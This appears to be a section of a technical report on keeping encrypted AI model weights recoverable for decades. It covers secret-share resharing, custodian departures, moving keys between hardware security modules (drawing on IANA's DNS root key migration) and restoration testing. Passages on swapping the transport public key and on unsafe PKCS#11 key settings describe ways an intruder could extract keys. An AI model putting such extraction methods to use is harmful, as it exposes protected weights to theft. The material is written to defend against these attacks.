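Its values at points 1 to 5 are 11, 5, 13, 4 and 9. Each custodian adds the matching value to the old share, and the new shares are 5, 15, 12, 27 and 29. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can check them with the same multipliers as before:

$$3 \cdot 5 - 3 \cdot 15 + 12 = -18 = 13 \pmod{31}.$$

The secret stays the same because the added curve is zero at x = 0. If a thief combines custodian 1's old share, 25, with the new shares of custodians 2 and 3, the same sum gives 42, which is 11 modulo 31 and not the secret.

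Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia extended the idea in 1997, so that one group can pass the secret to a different group with a different quorum. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 want to hand over to three new people, any two of whom should be able to recover the secret. Each old custodian treats their own share as a secret and splits it with a random straight line, here 25 + 5x, 10 + 8x and 30 + 2x. Each new custodian receives one value from every line and combines the three values with the old multipliers, 3, −3 and 1. The first newcomer receives 30, 18 and 1, and computes

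$$3 \cdot 30 - 3 \cdot 18 + 1 = 37 = 6 \pmod{31}.$$

The other two get 30 and 23. Any two of the newcomers can now recover the secret, 13, which no one has seen. For instance, the first two compute 2 · 6 − 30 = −18, which is 13 modulo 31.

Resharing needs a quorum of the old custodians, so it can't help an archive that has lost its quorum. It can also fail without warning if one of them sends a wrong value. Feldman's and Pedersen's checks catch this, and the new group should recover a test secret before anybody destroys an old share. In the example archive, which has two HSMs, it is easier to have one of them split the key again. Resharing is for cases where only the shares are left, or for a threshold scheme in which no device ever holds the whole key.

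### Why old shares stay dangerous

New shares don't cancel old ones. After both handovers in the example, anyone who collects the original shares 25, 10 and 30 can still recover the secret, 13. A written share can't expire, so the old shares remain dangerous until people destroy them or the secret they reveal no longer opens anything.

The risk from shares kept by former custodians grows with the number of people who have held one. At 5.5% turnover a year, a group of seven will see about 12 departures in 30 years, so about 19 people will have held a share. Suppose the developer passes on the same shares each time, every former custodian keeps a copy, and 5% of people are dishonest. The chance that dishonest people have between them held four different shares is then about 0.6%, compared with 0.019% for seven custodians who never change. At 15% turnover, nearly 40 people will have held a share,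 and the chance rises to about 6%.

Sealed cards make shares harder to copy, so the real risk is lower. Regular renewal reduces it further because colluders would need four shares from the same set, and only seven people ever held shares from each set.

For a permanent cure, the developer has to break the chain from an old share to the weights. In the example archive, four old shares give the storage key, which opens an encrypted copy of the root key, and the root key unwraps the data keys. The developer can cut this chain in two places:

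- It can generate a new storage key, encrypt the root key under it and destroy every copy of the root key encrypted under the old one. Four old shares then give a storage key with nothing to open. This is cheap, because there are only a few encrypted copies and they should never have left the two sites.
- It can generate a new root key, rewrap the 40 data keys, and destroy either every copy of the old root key or every data key wrapped under it. Otherwise anyone with four old shares, an old encrypted copy of the root key and an old tape can still read all 40 models.

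The developer should normally change the storage key when custodians leave, and change the root key only if it suspects that somebody has copied the encrypted root key or the root key itself. Before the developer destroys anything, several custodians must show that the new copies work. Neither change helps against a thief who already has the old copies.

### Resignation, dismissal, death and incapacity

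A resignation gives the developer time to do everything in order:

1. The custodian gives notice and stays in the role until the next session. If the sessions are quarterly and the notice period is one month, the developer calls an extra session.
2. The developer appoints a successor from a reserve of people it has already vetted and trained.
3. The departing custodian brings the card and the sealed share. The witness compares the number on the bag with the record.
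4. Five custodians unlock an HSM and register the successor's card. They cancel the old card, then insert it to make sure that the HSM refuses it, and repeat this on the HSM at the other site.
5. The successor takes over the sealed share if the seal is intact. Once a year, or earlier if a seal is broken, the developer changes the storage key and issues new shares to all seven.
6. The departing custodian signs a statement that they have kept no copy, and the developer updates the list of custodians, locations and emergency contacts.

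The departing custodian can be one of the five in step 4, which is a good reason to act before they leave. If another custodian has already left and a third is ill, the remaining four can't enrol anyone without the departing custodian's help.

When a custodian is dismissed, the other custodians should meet and cancel that person's card before the company tells them, or at the same time. The quorum must therefore be smaller than all seven custodians, so that the others can act without the dismissed person. The developer should assume that the person copied their share, and should change the storage key. One of the seven shares reveals nothing by itself, so this is less urgent unless the person has friends among the other custodians or several people leave after the same dispute. If the dismissed person also knew the combination of a safe, the developer has to change it the same day. IANA requires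 a new combination whenever it replaces a safe controller, even after a friendly departure.

When a custodian dies, the developer cancels their card at the next session and contacts the person named in its records. IANA's staff inspect a returned share for tampering, and if they can't show who has had it, they treat it as compromised. If the seal is intact, they can give the share to a successor. The developer should handle returned shares the same way until its deadline for writing them off.

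The response to each loss should depend on how many spare custodians remain. IANA's policy treats the permanent loss of two, three or four shares as one recovery case and the loss of more than four as another. With a quorum of five, the third loss makes the backup unreadable, so it needs a more urgent response than the second. In the example, where four shares are enough, the developer should call everybody together after the second loss at the latest, while the backup could still survive one more.

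Incapacity is the hardest case because it may go unnoticed and the custodian still has rights over their own bank box. A custodian with dementia may confirm every year that the share is safe without being able to find it. After an accident, relatives may have no authority to open the box. The agreement that the custodian signs on the first day should therefore say that the card and the share belong to the developer, name someone who may retrieve them, and let the developer replace a custodian who twice in a row fails to produce the sealed bag when asked. A deposit box in the joint names of the custodian and a law firm would avoid the delay that Kaminsky's family faced, but the firm would then have to be as trustworthy as the custodian.

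### Knowledge that leaves with people

A successor can receive a card and a share intact and still not know what to do with them. Somebody has to know which cards belong to which HSM, which root key protects which tapes, why the script includes a step that looks redundant, and whom to call at the vault. Prime Trust's old wallets show how people can lose track of what equipment is for after a migration and a change of management.

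IANA protects this knowledge better than most organisations. Its annotated ceremony scripts are public, and in his 2022 slides Davies gave keeping knowledge as the reason for staggering replacements. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists 16 documents that it reviews every year, including a plan for transferring the whole operation to a successor. Even so, when asked at the 2021 workshop how many share holders a recovery needs, Davies answered four, but IANA's rules require five. He was speaking off the cuff, and a recovery team would have read the rules first, but an organisation without written rules would have had only his answer to rely on.

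An AI developer is likely to write less down, because it has fewer people watching and good reasons for secrecy. It can keep a sealed manual at each site, and a copy elsewhere, listing every root key ever used, its check value, the tapes that depend on it and the number of custodians needed. The manual should assign duties to roles rather than named people, so that a reorganisation doesn't leave any duty unassigned.

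The handover can expose gaps in the written script. The successor carries out the session from the script while the departing custodian watches and speaks up only to prevent a mistake. The witness records each interruption, and the developer corrects the script before the departing custodian's last day. After that, the developer would have to rely on a former employee's goodwill to fill the gaps, and after a death it would have nobody to ask.

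## Moving keys between generations of hardware security modules

HSMs usually leave service sooner than the people who unlock them. At a departure rate of 5.5% a year, IANA's custodians would serve for about 18 years on average. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists when staff introduced and destroyed eight of its HSMs, which lasted about six years each. An archive that must stay readable for 30 years will therefore need several sets of devices, and the developer will have to move all 40 data keys to the new devices at each change.

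### What ends a device's life

An HSM can become unusable while its electronics still work, because the manufacturer stops selling the model and later stops repairing it and fixing its software. After that, an owner whose unit breaks depends on spares. The maker of the Keyper PLUS, the HSM that held the DNS root key, gave customers 12 months to buy more units and almost 25 months of support. A developer that takes its HSMs out of the safe only every few years could miss both dates unless someone is assigned to read the manufacturer's notices.

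Some HSMs monitor their own casing and wipe their keys if someone opens it, even when unplugged in storage. This monitoring needs constant power, so a flat battery can also wipe the keys. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* warns that relying on long-life batteries can create a single point of failure. Weight archives are especially exposed to this risk because their HSMs spend nearly all their time in a safe.

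A device's certificate can also expire while the device still works. The American standard FIPS 140 sets four levels of security for cryptographic devices and software, and NIST lists the products validated against it. Since February 2017, NIST has by default treated a validation as out of date after five years. It has also replaced FIPS 140-2 with a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. All remaining FIPS 140-2 validations became "historical" on 21 September 2026, as Ivezic (2026) confirmed that day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*.

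The change had little immediate effect on anyone who already owned a device. The consultancy Encryption Consulting pointed out that an HSM with a historical certificate encrypts and signs exactly as it did before. NIST tells federal agencies not to include such products in new procurements, but lets them decide whether to keep using the ones they have. It also supports buying more for existing systems, and it warned that the choice of FIPS 140-3 products might be limited for several years. An AI developer that stores old models is not a federal agency, so the date applies to it only through its contracts or its own policies. The indirect effect is probably larger, since a manufacturer has less reason to keep making a model that its government customers can't buy for new systems.

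An older rule change is more relevant to archives. At the end of 2017, NIST moved products that used earlier key-wrapping methods to the historical list. A manufacturer may leave a withdrawn method out of its next model, and then only the old device could unwrap data keys that an archive had wrapped with that method. NIST does allow for old data. For example, it still approves Triple-DES, an ageing cipher, for decryption as "legacy use", though it no longer approves it for encryption. But manufacturers don't have to include everything that NIST permits.

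The equipment needed to use an HSM also becomes obsolete. A device from 2026 needs a driver, the software through which a computer operates it, written for the operating systems of the time. A laptop bought in 2045 may not run that driver or have the right socket. Smart cards need a reader that somebody still makes or has kept. IANA solves part of this problem by publishing the complete operating system for its ceremony laptop, a 614-megabyte file, with the records of each ceremony. A developer could store a similar file in the safe with the HSM, along with the driver, two laptops and several card readers.

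### The DNS root changes manufacturers

On 6 March 2023, the British company Ultra announced the end of its Keyper PLUS HSM. Sales would stop after 12 months, and support would last until 31 March 2025 unless a contract provided otherwise (Croall, 2023, *End of Life of Ultra Intelligence & Communications' KeyperPLUS*). IANA told the DNS community on 13 April (*Root Zone KSK HSM Update*, 2023). Ultra was leaving the business and had no successor product. IANA's staff could copy a private key from one Keyper to another, but the device could not export the key to another manufacturer's HSM.

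The news came two weeks before IANA was due to generate its next root key at a ceremony, for use from about 2025 to 2029. IANA generated the key anyway, on 27 April, because having no new key would have limited its options. In July it planned to copy the key to the second site but held off adding it to the published files that tell software which root keys to trust. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* explained that IANA would probably abandon the key for one made on a new platform, but would keep it in case that plan failed. Meanwhile, IANA bought more Keypers as replacements and spares. Verisign had the same problem with the HSMs that held its working keys.

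The April key never signed anything in production. Wessels of Verisign and Arends of ICANN (2026) explained that it would have outlasted support for its hardware. IANA lists it as "Abandoned" in the status table of *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

ICANN looked for an HSM that could keep its keys through long periods in a safe without external power. It also wanted the device to require a quorum for configuration, operation and backups, to keep logs, to fit the existing safe, and to come from a company likely to stay in business. The HSM had to support PKCS#11, a standard programming interface for HSMs from different manufacturers. The criteria did not include the ability to move a key to another manufacturer's device, although its absence had caused the problem. ICANN could manage without this ability because it could always generate a new signing key, but an archive should make it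 one of its most important criteria.

Two products reached the final tests, and ICANN found both suitable. It preferred the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 to a Utimaco card in an enclosure because the Luna has a built-in screen and makes its backups on a second, dedicated HSM. The Luna was under review for level 3 of FIPS 140-3, whereas the Keyper had reached level 4, the highest level of the older standard. IANA's rules required level 4, so IANA had to amend its practice statement.

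ICANN considered battery-powered monitoring of the casing the main difference between levels 3 and 4. It argued that losing this monitoring didn't matter, because it would respond in the same way at either level if intruders reached the HSMs. That argument is convincing for a signing key, which IANA can replace, but not for a decryption key, because nobody can undo its theft. If a flat battery wipes one HSM, the developer can reload the root key from the other HSM or the backup shares. An archive with tested backups therefore has more reason than the DNS root to use a device that wipes itself.

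IANA generated the new key on a Luna in Culpeper on 26 April 2024 and loaded it into the HSMs in El Segundo in July. ICANN's plan called for all seven Culpeper officers and all seven share holders to attend the first session in person, because staff had to create every set of credentials in one sequence. One passage of the plan allows staff to clone credentials at any time, but another rules out making duplicates after the original session. A developer should settle this question on a test device, because the answer determines whether it can replace a lost card without calling everyone back.

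The longest wait was for resolvers, the servers that look up names for users and check the signatures, to learn the new key before IANA could rely on it. IANA published the key on 11 January 2025. Most resolvers accept a new root key automatically after seeing it for 30 days, and after about 500 days more than 95% of those that report their keys had it, according to Wessels and Arends. The new key took over on 11 October 2026. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was reviewing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated faults. One administrator reported undelivered email on servers with older versions of Ubuntu, and one user had a router whose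 software had only the old key.

The move was finished 43 months after the manufacturer's letter. For the last 18 of those months, the key that protected the DNS root was in devices that no longer had standard support.

IANA is retiring the Keypers gradually. It destroyed two at Culpeper in April 2026, publishing the certificates of destruction with the records in *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), and two more at El Segundo in August. Four newer ones remain. At both ceremonies, staff needed working Keypers to make signatures that would have let them return to the old key if the change had gone badly. IANA plans to delete the old key at Culpeper on 29 April 2027, after revoking it in January. ICANN has scheduled the destruction of the old key and the remaining Keypers at El Segundo for the third quarter.

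A member of an ICANN mailing list asked whether the same trouble would recur whenever a manufacturer discontinued a product. Aaron, who replied for IANA, thought the next move would be easier because Thales is a large supplier, several generations of its HSMs have used the same credential tokens, and IANA could reuse much of its plan. He also expected the Lunas to last much longer than each root key, so IANA could move to new HSMs when it was changing the key anyway. In April 2027, IANA intends to introduce six new HSMs at the ceremony that generates the next key. That key will use a different signature algorithm, according to Domain Brief.

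### Why a new root key does not rescue an archive

IANA never moved a private key from a Keyper to a Luna. The old key will stay on Keypers until it is retired, and the new one took over because resolvers had added it to the keys they trust.

If the developer of the 40-model archive bought new HSMs, generated a new root key and destroyed the old HSMs, the next model to retire would be safe under the new key. But nobody could read the first 40, because the new key cannot decrypt what the old one encrypted. Before destroying the old HSMs, the developer has to either move the old root key into the new HSMs or have the old HSMs unwrap each data key so that the new ones can wrap it again.

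Unlike IANA, the developer doesn't have to wait for DNS resolvers to adopt a new key, so it could finish the cryptographic work in a day. But it needs a working old HSM that day, whereas IANA could have published a replacement key even if all its Keyper HSMs had failed.

Backup shares may not help, because the manufacturer may store the encrypted copy of the root key in a format that only its own devices can load. IANA's Keypers had this weakness, since one Keyper could read another's encrypted backup but another manufacturer's HSM could not. The Lunas also back up only to Luna backup HSMs. Four custodians could bring intact shares in 2050 and still have no working device that can load the backup.

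A developer can protect against this in two ways. It can keep several spare HSMs of the old model, as IANA did, and check them from time to time, because their batteries run down too. Before buying, it can also insist on a backup in a published format that a competent programmer could decode from the documentation. The published format is the better choice over 30 years, but it lets anyone with four shares and the encrypted copy rebuild the root key on an ordinary computer.

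### Rewrapping the 40 data keys

The developer should begin while the manufacturer still supports the old HSMs. Rewrapping then goes as follows:

1. **Inventory.** Staff list every wrapped data key, every place where a copy is stored, and the root key that wrapped it. They build the list from the weight files and compare it with the key records, so that a model missing from either list shows up. A model that is missing from both is the one most likely to be lost.
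2. **New root key.** The custodians set up the new HSMs and generate a new root key in a ceremony like the founding one. They load its backup into the second HSM before anything depends on it.
3. **Transport key.** The new HSM generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. Staff carry the public key to the old HSM. The witness reads out its checksum, and the custodians compare it with the one on the new HSM's screen. Many HSMs can also produce a signed statement that a private key exists only inside a genuine device.
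4. **Unwrapping.** Five of the seven custodians unlock the old HSM. It unwraps one data key internally and releases it encrypted under the new HSM's public key.
5. **Wrapping.** The new HSM decrypts that message and wraps the data key under the new root key. The result is another 40 bytes. Staff repeat steps 4 and 5 for each of the 40 keys.
6. **Verification.** Both HSMs encrypt the same fixed message with each data key, and the witness checks that the results match. The new HSM then unwraps each data key from the stored 40 bytes and uses it to decrypt one chunk of the corresponding model. If the tag stored with the chunk matches, the key is right. Forty chunks are little work even for an HSM, and no data key has to enter an ordinary computer.
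7. **Distribution.** Staff store the new wrapped keys with every copy of the weights. They either bring distant tapes up to date or store the new keys beside them, with a note saying which HSM opens them.
8. **Waiting.** The developer keeps the old HSMs, cards and shares until staff have opened every model from every copy by the new route.
9. **Destruction.** The custodians wipe the old root key from each HSM and destroy its backups. They record the serial numbers of the devices.

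The public key in step 3 is the most dangerous part of the procedure. If a thief replaces it with their own, the old HSM will encrypt all 40 data keys for the thief, with the custodians' approval. The same substitution during an ordinary restoration would expose only one model. The custodians should therefore read the checksum from the new HSM's own screen, because a compromised laptop could display a false one. ICANN's preference for a built-in screen makes particular sense here.

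Someone could also copy the 40 encrypted messages in transit between the HSMs and store them. If the temporary key uses an older public-key method such as RSA, a large quantum computer could one day decrypt them. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing such methods, but few certified HSMs support the replacements yet. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) counted 854 validation records under FIPS 140-3. Only 23 covered either of two main post-quantum algorithms, and six of those were for HSMs. Hurst also found that a widely used software library was certified about 19 months after the release that added the algorithms.

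A developer that moves its keys before suitable HSMs are available can avoid public-key encryption by having several custodians each type one part of a random symmetric key into both HSMs. Each HSM combines the parts internally, and the old one encrypts the data keys with the combined key. If the developer uses public-key encryption instead, it should keep the messages on an offline laptop and destroy the laptop's storage when the session ends.

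The overlap in step 8 costs little. IANA introduced its second pair of Keypers at El Segundo in August 2015 and wiped the first pair a year later. At Culpeper the two pairs overlapped for 18 months. In February 2018 IANA destroyed one old device as a test, more than a year before it destroyed the others. An archive needs a longer overlap because nobody uses most of its contents. Suppose that at each move staff mishandle one data key in a thousand and nobody notices before the old HSM is gone. The chance of losing at least one of the 40 models is then about 4% after one move and 18% after five.

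### Lock-in or theft

PKCS#11 provides commands that tell an HSM to wrap one of its keys under another, or to import a key that another device has wrapped. The developer can use these commands for steps 4 and 5 even if the two HSMs come from different manufacturers, as long as both support the same wrapping method. It should test the transfer with throwaway keys before buying the new HSM.

Each key also carries settings that limit what people can do with it. If staff mark a key as non-extractable when they create it, the HSM will never release it through these commands, even encrypted, and nobody can change that setting later. Another setting lets a key leave only when encrypted under a wrapping key that the HSM's security officer has marked as trusted. Without this restriction, an intruder with access to an unlocked HSM could import their own key and use it to wrap every extractable key.

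Some combinations of settings are also unsafe. If one key in the HSM can both wrap other keys and decrypt ordinary data, an intruder could wrap an extractable root key under it, then ask the HSM to decrypt the result as ordinary data. The HSM would return the root key in readable form. A developer should check for this combination before the founding ceremony, because the HSM's default settings may not prevent it.

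Manufacturers offer an easier way to move a key between their own products. Thales Luna HSMs that share a domain credential can clone keys to one another and to Luna backup HSMs. A developer that stays with Thales could add a new Luna to the domain, copy the root key across and leave the wrapped data keys unchanged, as long as Thales still supports cloning between the two generations. Cloning doesn't work with other manufacturers' devices, so if Thales leaves the market, the developer will have to rewrap the data keys.

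Cloud key services take lock-in further. The provider keeps the root key in its own HSMs and never releases it, so a customer sends in a wrapped data key and gets the data key back. The provider also replaces the hardware, so customers avoid the migration work this section describes. But the archive then depends on an account, a contract and a service all lasting 30 years. To leave, the developer has the service unwrap all 40 data keys and wraps them again elsewhere. This takes minutes but is possible only while the account is open. Some services let a customer import a root key and keep the original outside, but if the service uses its own format for wrapped keys, the original may still not open them anywhere else.

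Making the root key non-exportable mainly protects future models and makes theft easier to notice. The usual argument for it is that nobody can steal the key without stealing the HSM, but this protects an archive less than it protects the DNS, because an archive's HSM has to release data keys. Five dishonest custodians who can unlock the HSM can unwrap all 40 data keys and read every model whose files they have, without extracting the root key. If they could export the root key, they could also unwrap any data keys the developer later wrapped under it, away from the cameras and the HSM's log.

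Lock-in to one manufacturer makes a developer lose its keys only if every compatible device fails before the developer has rewrapped them. A developer that replaces its HSMs on schedule can keep its root key non-exportable and still change manufacturers, because only the data keys have to move. The risk is that it neglects these replacements, for example after a merger or a bankruptcy.

Using HSMs from two manufacturers reduces the risk of losing access to the keys if one company leaves the market. The developer can generate one root key in a Luna and a different one in another company's HSM, then wrap every data key under both, which adds 1,600 bytes to the archive. If either company leaves, the developer can unwrap the data keys with the other HSM and rewrap them for a replacement. However, a thief then has to defeat only the weaker HSM. For retired models, which the developer might not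 look at for years, protection against neglect is probably worth this added exposure, as long as both devices require the same quorum.

### How many moves in 30 years

IANA's record gives a rough idea of how often an archive would have to move.

| HSMs at IANA's two sites | Introduced | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| Keypers 1 and 2 | 2010 | Wiped in 2016, destroyed by August 2019 |
| Keypers 3 and 4 | 2015 | Destroyed between 2019 and 2022 |
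| Keyper 5 | 2019 | Destroyed in 2026 |
| Keyper 6 | 2021 and 2022 | Destroyed in 2026 |
| Keypers 7 and 8 | 2023 and 2024 | Awaiting destruction in 2027 |
| Thales Lunas | 2024 | In use |

If each set of HSMs lasts six years, the developer replaces it in years 6, 12, 18 and 24, and so moves the keys four times. If each set lasts four and a half years, the shortest life on IANA's list, the developer moves them six times. Some of IANA's Keypers had such short lives because of the change of manufacturer, so four moves is the better guess for a developer that buys early in a product's life.

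Moving keys between different manufacturers' modules is rarer and harder. IANA had to do it once in about 16 and a half years. At that rate, an archive would expect about 1.8 such moves in 30 years, with an 84% chance of at least one. This estimate rests on a single case, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Even at half the rate, the chance of at least one move is about 60%, so a developer should plan for one from the beginning.

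A developer could wait for each manufacturer's end-of-support letter before moving its keys to new HSMs, or it could move them every six years regardless of the market. A fixed schedule costs more in hardware, but staff can move the keys while the old device still has support and some of the people who set it up are still there. At IANA's long-run departure rate, about five of the seven custodians from one move would attend the next. If 15% left each year, fewer than three would, and the new custodians would have to learn the old HSM from its manual before they could retire it.

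## Testing whether the archive can still be decrypted

The 40 models may all go unused between hardware changes, so a blank HSM or a forgotten PIN can go unnoticed for years. The developer can find such faults only by trying to use the archive. Smaller tests catch many of them and expose less, so the developer doesn't have to restore a whole model every time.

### What each test proves

The tests below run from the easiest to the most thorough.

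| Test | What success proves | Faults it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians confirm that they hold their cards and shares | Nobody has mislaid anything | A dead chip, a forgotten PIN |
| The HSMs and laptops start up | The electronics work | An HSM that has wiped its keys |
| Five custodians unlock an HSM, and it reproduces the root key's check value | Their cards, their PINs and the root key work | A missing wrapped data key, a bad backup share |
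| A small test file decrypts | The HSM and the software can still unwrap a data key and read a file | Faults in the keys or files of a particular model |
| A piece of real weights decrypts and matches its recorded checksum | That model's data key is present and correct | Missing software or files needed to run the model |
| A whole model runs and answers stored prompts as before | People can use that model | Faults in the other 39 models or in other copies |

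For its recovery share holders, IANA relies mostly on the first test. Each holder sends a picture of the share with a secret phrase that IANA supplies, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. The phrase shows that the picture is recent, but a photograph can't show whether the chip in the card still works. Kim Davies told the ICANN workshop in 2021 that IANA tried to use all the officers' cards at its quarterly ceremonies but had not seen the share holders since 2010. Because smart cards don't last forever, he suggested bringing the holders together every five to ten years to retest their cards and issue new ones. IANA had planned to do this in 2020 or 2021, but the pandemic delayed the work, and IANA didn't reissue the cards until 2024.

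A custodian can check a share more thoroughly without travelling by using an offline card reader to read it and compare it with the checksum recorded on the first day. The custodian has to open the sealed bag to do this, so a witness should attend and seal the share in a new bag.

SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, found a gap in its backups that an unlocking test would have missed. After replacing its HSMs in 2021, its staff worked through what-if scenarios, including the loss of every key. Stefan Ubbink, an engineer there, told the same workshop that they expected to restore the keys from a backup, then noticed that it was incomplete. It always contained the main signing key, but the signing software created new working keys every 90 days, and some of those had never been backed up. The staff set the software to require backups and to create a year's worth of keys at a time, so that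 one backup would cover them all. They also added reminders and alerts.

A weight archive could have the same gap. The developer might back up the root key on the first day, then fail to copy the wrapped data key of a model retired in year 8. Every test with the root key would still succeed, and the test file would still decrypt. A developer can prevent this by marking a model as archived only after software has found its wrapped data key beside every copy of the weights.

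Missing software can go unnoticed even longer, and so can a missing smaller file that the model needs, such as the table that converts text into the model's numeric input. If somebody left that table out of the archive, every piece of the weights would still match its checksum.

Staff need a record to compare the fully restored model with. Before retiring a model, they can run about a hundred prompts and store the probabilities the model gives for the next word. Comparing exact text works poorly, because different computers round numbers differently and one changed word can alter everything after it. Small differences in the probabilities are harmless, but a wrong table or a scrambled file would change them completely.

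### Testing without exposing weights or keys

Tests are safest when they decrypt something worthless to a thief. Staff can use the test file from the founding ceremony, as long as they rewrap its data key whenever they rewrap the others. The developer can also archive a tiny model for each family of real ones, with the same design and file format. Running these models every year exercises nearly all the software needed for a full restoration.

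IANA's 2022 procedure tests new HSMs in a similar way. Staff load the keys into the new device, then have it sign a duplicate of the request already being processed at the ceremony. This shows that the device and the officers' cards work, without using the key to sign anything new.

When testing real weights, the developer can avoid releasing a model's data key by having the HSM decrypt a single chunk internally, as in the checks after rewrapping. If a chunk is one megabyte, the output is a millionth of the model. Testing one chunk from each of the 40 models produces 40 megabytes of decrypted weights, which staff can delete after comparing checksums.

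This test doesn't detect damage elsewhere in the files, but storage staff can check for that without a key. They can calculate checksums of the encrypted files at any time and compare them with the original checksums. If the developer fully decrypted every file once, when it archived the model, the two checks together cover almost the whole archive.

Full restorations cover the archive much more slowly than chunk tests. At one model a year, the developer would need 40 years to restore all 40 models. If two of the models had bad data keys, restoring five models chosen at random would have only a 24% chance of finding at least one bad key. A single session that tried to decrypt a chunk from every model would find both.

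When the developer does restore a whole model, it should use a machine that has never been on a network and destroy the machine's storage afterwards. The machine doesn't need to be powerful. Software can load one layer of the model at a time, pass all the prompts through it and move on to the next, so it reads the terabyte of weights only once. An ordinary server could finish within hours, which is too slow for serving customers but fast enough for a test.

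Two further choices decide how much a test covers:

- **The device.** Staff should often use the second HSM in place of the main one. It gets the least use, and if the test damages something, the main HSM still works. To test the backup shares, the developer should buy a third HSM, because wiping one of its two working devices for practice would remove the redundancy that the test is meant to check.
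- **The custodians.** Suppose five custodians attend each year, and the session alternates between the two sites. If custodians 1 to 5 attend in years 1 and 4, and custodians 3 to 7 in years 2 and 3, every card has worked on both HSMs within four years. Sending the same five reliable people each time would leave two cards untested.

The test should also simulate a particular disaster. At the workshop, Davies pointed out that IANA kept its encrypted backups in the same buildings as the HSMs they backed up. He could think of few disasters that would disable every HSM and leave the backups usable, and he asked whether a third site might be a better investment. A developer could find this kind of weakness by trying to restore a model without using one of its sites. IANA's policy lists four ways of recovering keys, from reloading one HSM to rebuilding both HSMs at a site with the share holders'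 help, and requires written procedures for each. A successful test of one is little evidence that the others work.

### What checks have found

On 11 February 2020, during routine maintenance, IANA found a fault in equipment it needed for a ceremony the next day (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). The manufacturer had stopped supporting the locks on the two safes at El Segundo, so IANA had arranged to open each safe one last time and replace its lock. The first replacement went smoothly. One of the Crypto Officers wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the lock on the second safe failed and would not open.

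IANA considered moving the ceremony to its replica site in Culpeper. It briefed the officers on 12 February and booked the repair for the 14th, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). The locksmith drilled through the safe, which is the manufacturer's method for this failure. The job should have taken a few hours but took two days, according to APNIC's account. The ceremony went ahead on the evening of Saturday 15 February, without some optional steps. Davies said it was the first ceremony IANA had rescheduled in ten years.

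The check gave IANA only one day's warning, but that was enough for the officers to change their flights. Three of them could stay, exactly the number needed to activate the HSM. With only two, IANA would have had to reconvene later or change its next ceremony in Culpeper. It could have done either because it signs well in advance. An archive has no signing deadline, but it may have no replica site either, so its staff should open every safe well before a session that brings in custodians from abroad.

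IANA also tests new equipment before a ceremony depends on it. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 57* records separate sessions in April 2025 to test the ceremony laptop and maintain a safe. IANA introduced a new backup HSM at Culpeper on 13 November 2025 and another at El Segundo in February 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) includes a script and footage from three cameras for the El Segundo acceptance test alone. The 2022 procedure requires an acceptance test before any HSM enters service, but the only check it prescribes is comparing the serial and bag numbers with the manufacturer's list. This detects a swapped or opened device, but staff have to load a backup and use it to learn whether the device can restore a key.

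Even well-practised sessions rarely go to plan. In LACNIC's *dns root key signing*, an officer wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years in the role without an exception to the script. Custodians who meet once every five years should expect more exceptions.

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes from the live server while trying to repair a lagging copy of the company's main database. According to GitLab's own account, staff then looked for the daily backups and found that there were none. The backup program was older than the database and had been stopping with an error, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. Disk snapshots were not switched on for the database servers. Staff recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours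 earlier, but the company lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

GitLab's backup failure didn't involve an encryption key, but an archive could easily have the same fault, because a program that no longer matches its data can fail for years without anyone noticing. GitLab needed its backup within minutes of the mistake, but an archive's owner might not look for one until the people who wrote the backup program had retired.

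NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, tells agencies to test their backups for reliability and integrity. For the systems whose failure would do most harm, it also tells them to restore a sample of the backed-up data during contingency tests. A separate control covers keeping information available after users lose their keys. NIST's contingency-planning guide, SP 800-34, calls for a full-scale exercise for the same systems, including recovery at another site. Each organisation decides how often to run its tests. An archive's owner could arguably satisfy the integrity test by comparing checksums of encrypted files that nobody can decrypt, so the restoration exercise matters more.

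IANA's disaster recovery procedure includes step-by-step instructions for a lost root key but no timetable for rehearsing them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) lists the failure of every backup as one way it could lose the key.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

If a fault is equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests and two and a half years with tests every five years. Other parts of the archive can also fail during that time.

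Suppose that each of the developer's two HSMs silently loses its keys at a rate of 5% a year, and that each of the seven backup shares silently becomes unusable at a rate of 3% a year. These rates are illustrative. After T years without a test, the chance that a part with failure rate r is faulty is

$$p = 1 - e^{-rT}.$$

Suppose also that each test finds every fault and that staff can repair them all if one HSM or four shares still work. The developer then loses the root key permanently only if both HSMs are blank and at least four of the seven shares are unusable at the same test. For one interval, the probability is

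$$P_{\text{loss}} = p_{\text{HSM}}^2 \sum_{j=4}^{7} \binom{7}{j}\, p_{\text{share}}^{\,j}\,(1-p_{\text{share}})^{7-j}.$$

With yearly tests, $p_{\text{HSM}}$ is 4.9% and $p_{\text{share}}$ is 3.0%, and the result is about 0.06 in a million per interval. With five-yearly tests, they are 22% and 14%, and the result is about 450 in a million per interval. The table shows the sum over all intervals in 30 years.

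| Probability over 30 years | Yearly tests | Five-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find both HSMs blank at some test | 6.9% | 26% |
| Staff find fewer than four usable shares at some test | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Both happen at the same test, so the 40 models are lost | 0.0002% | 0.27% |

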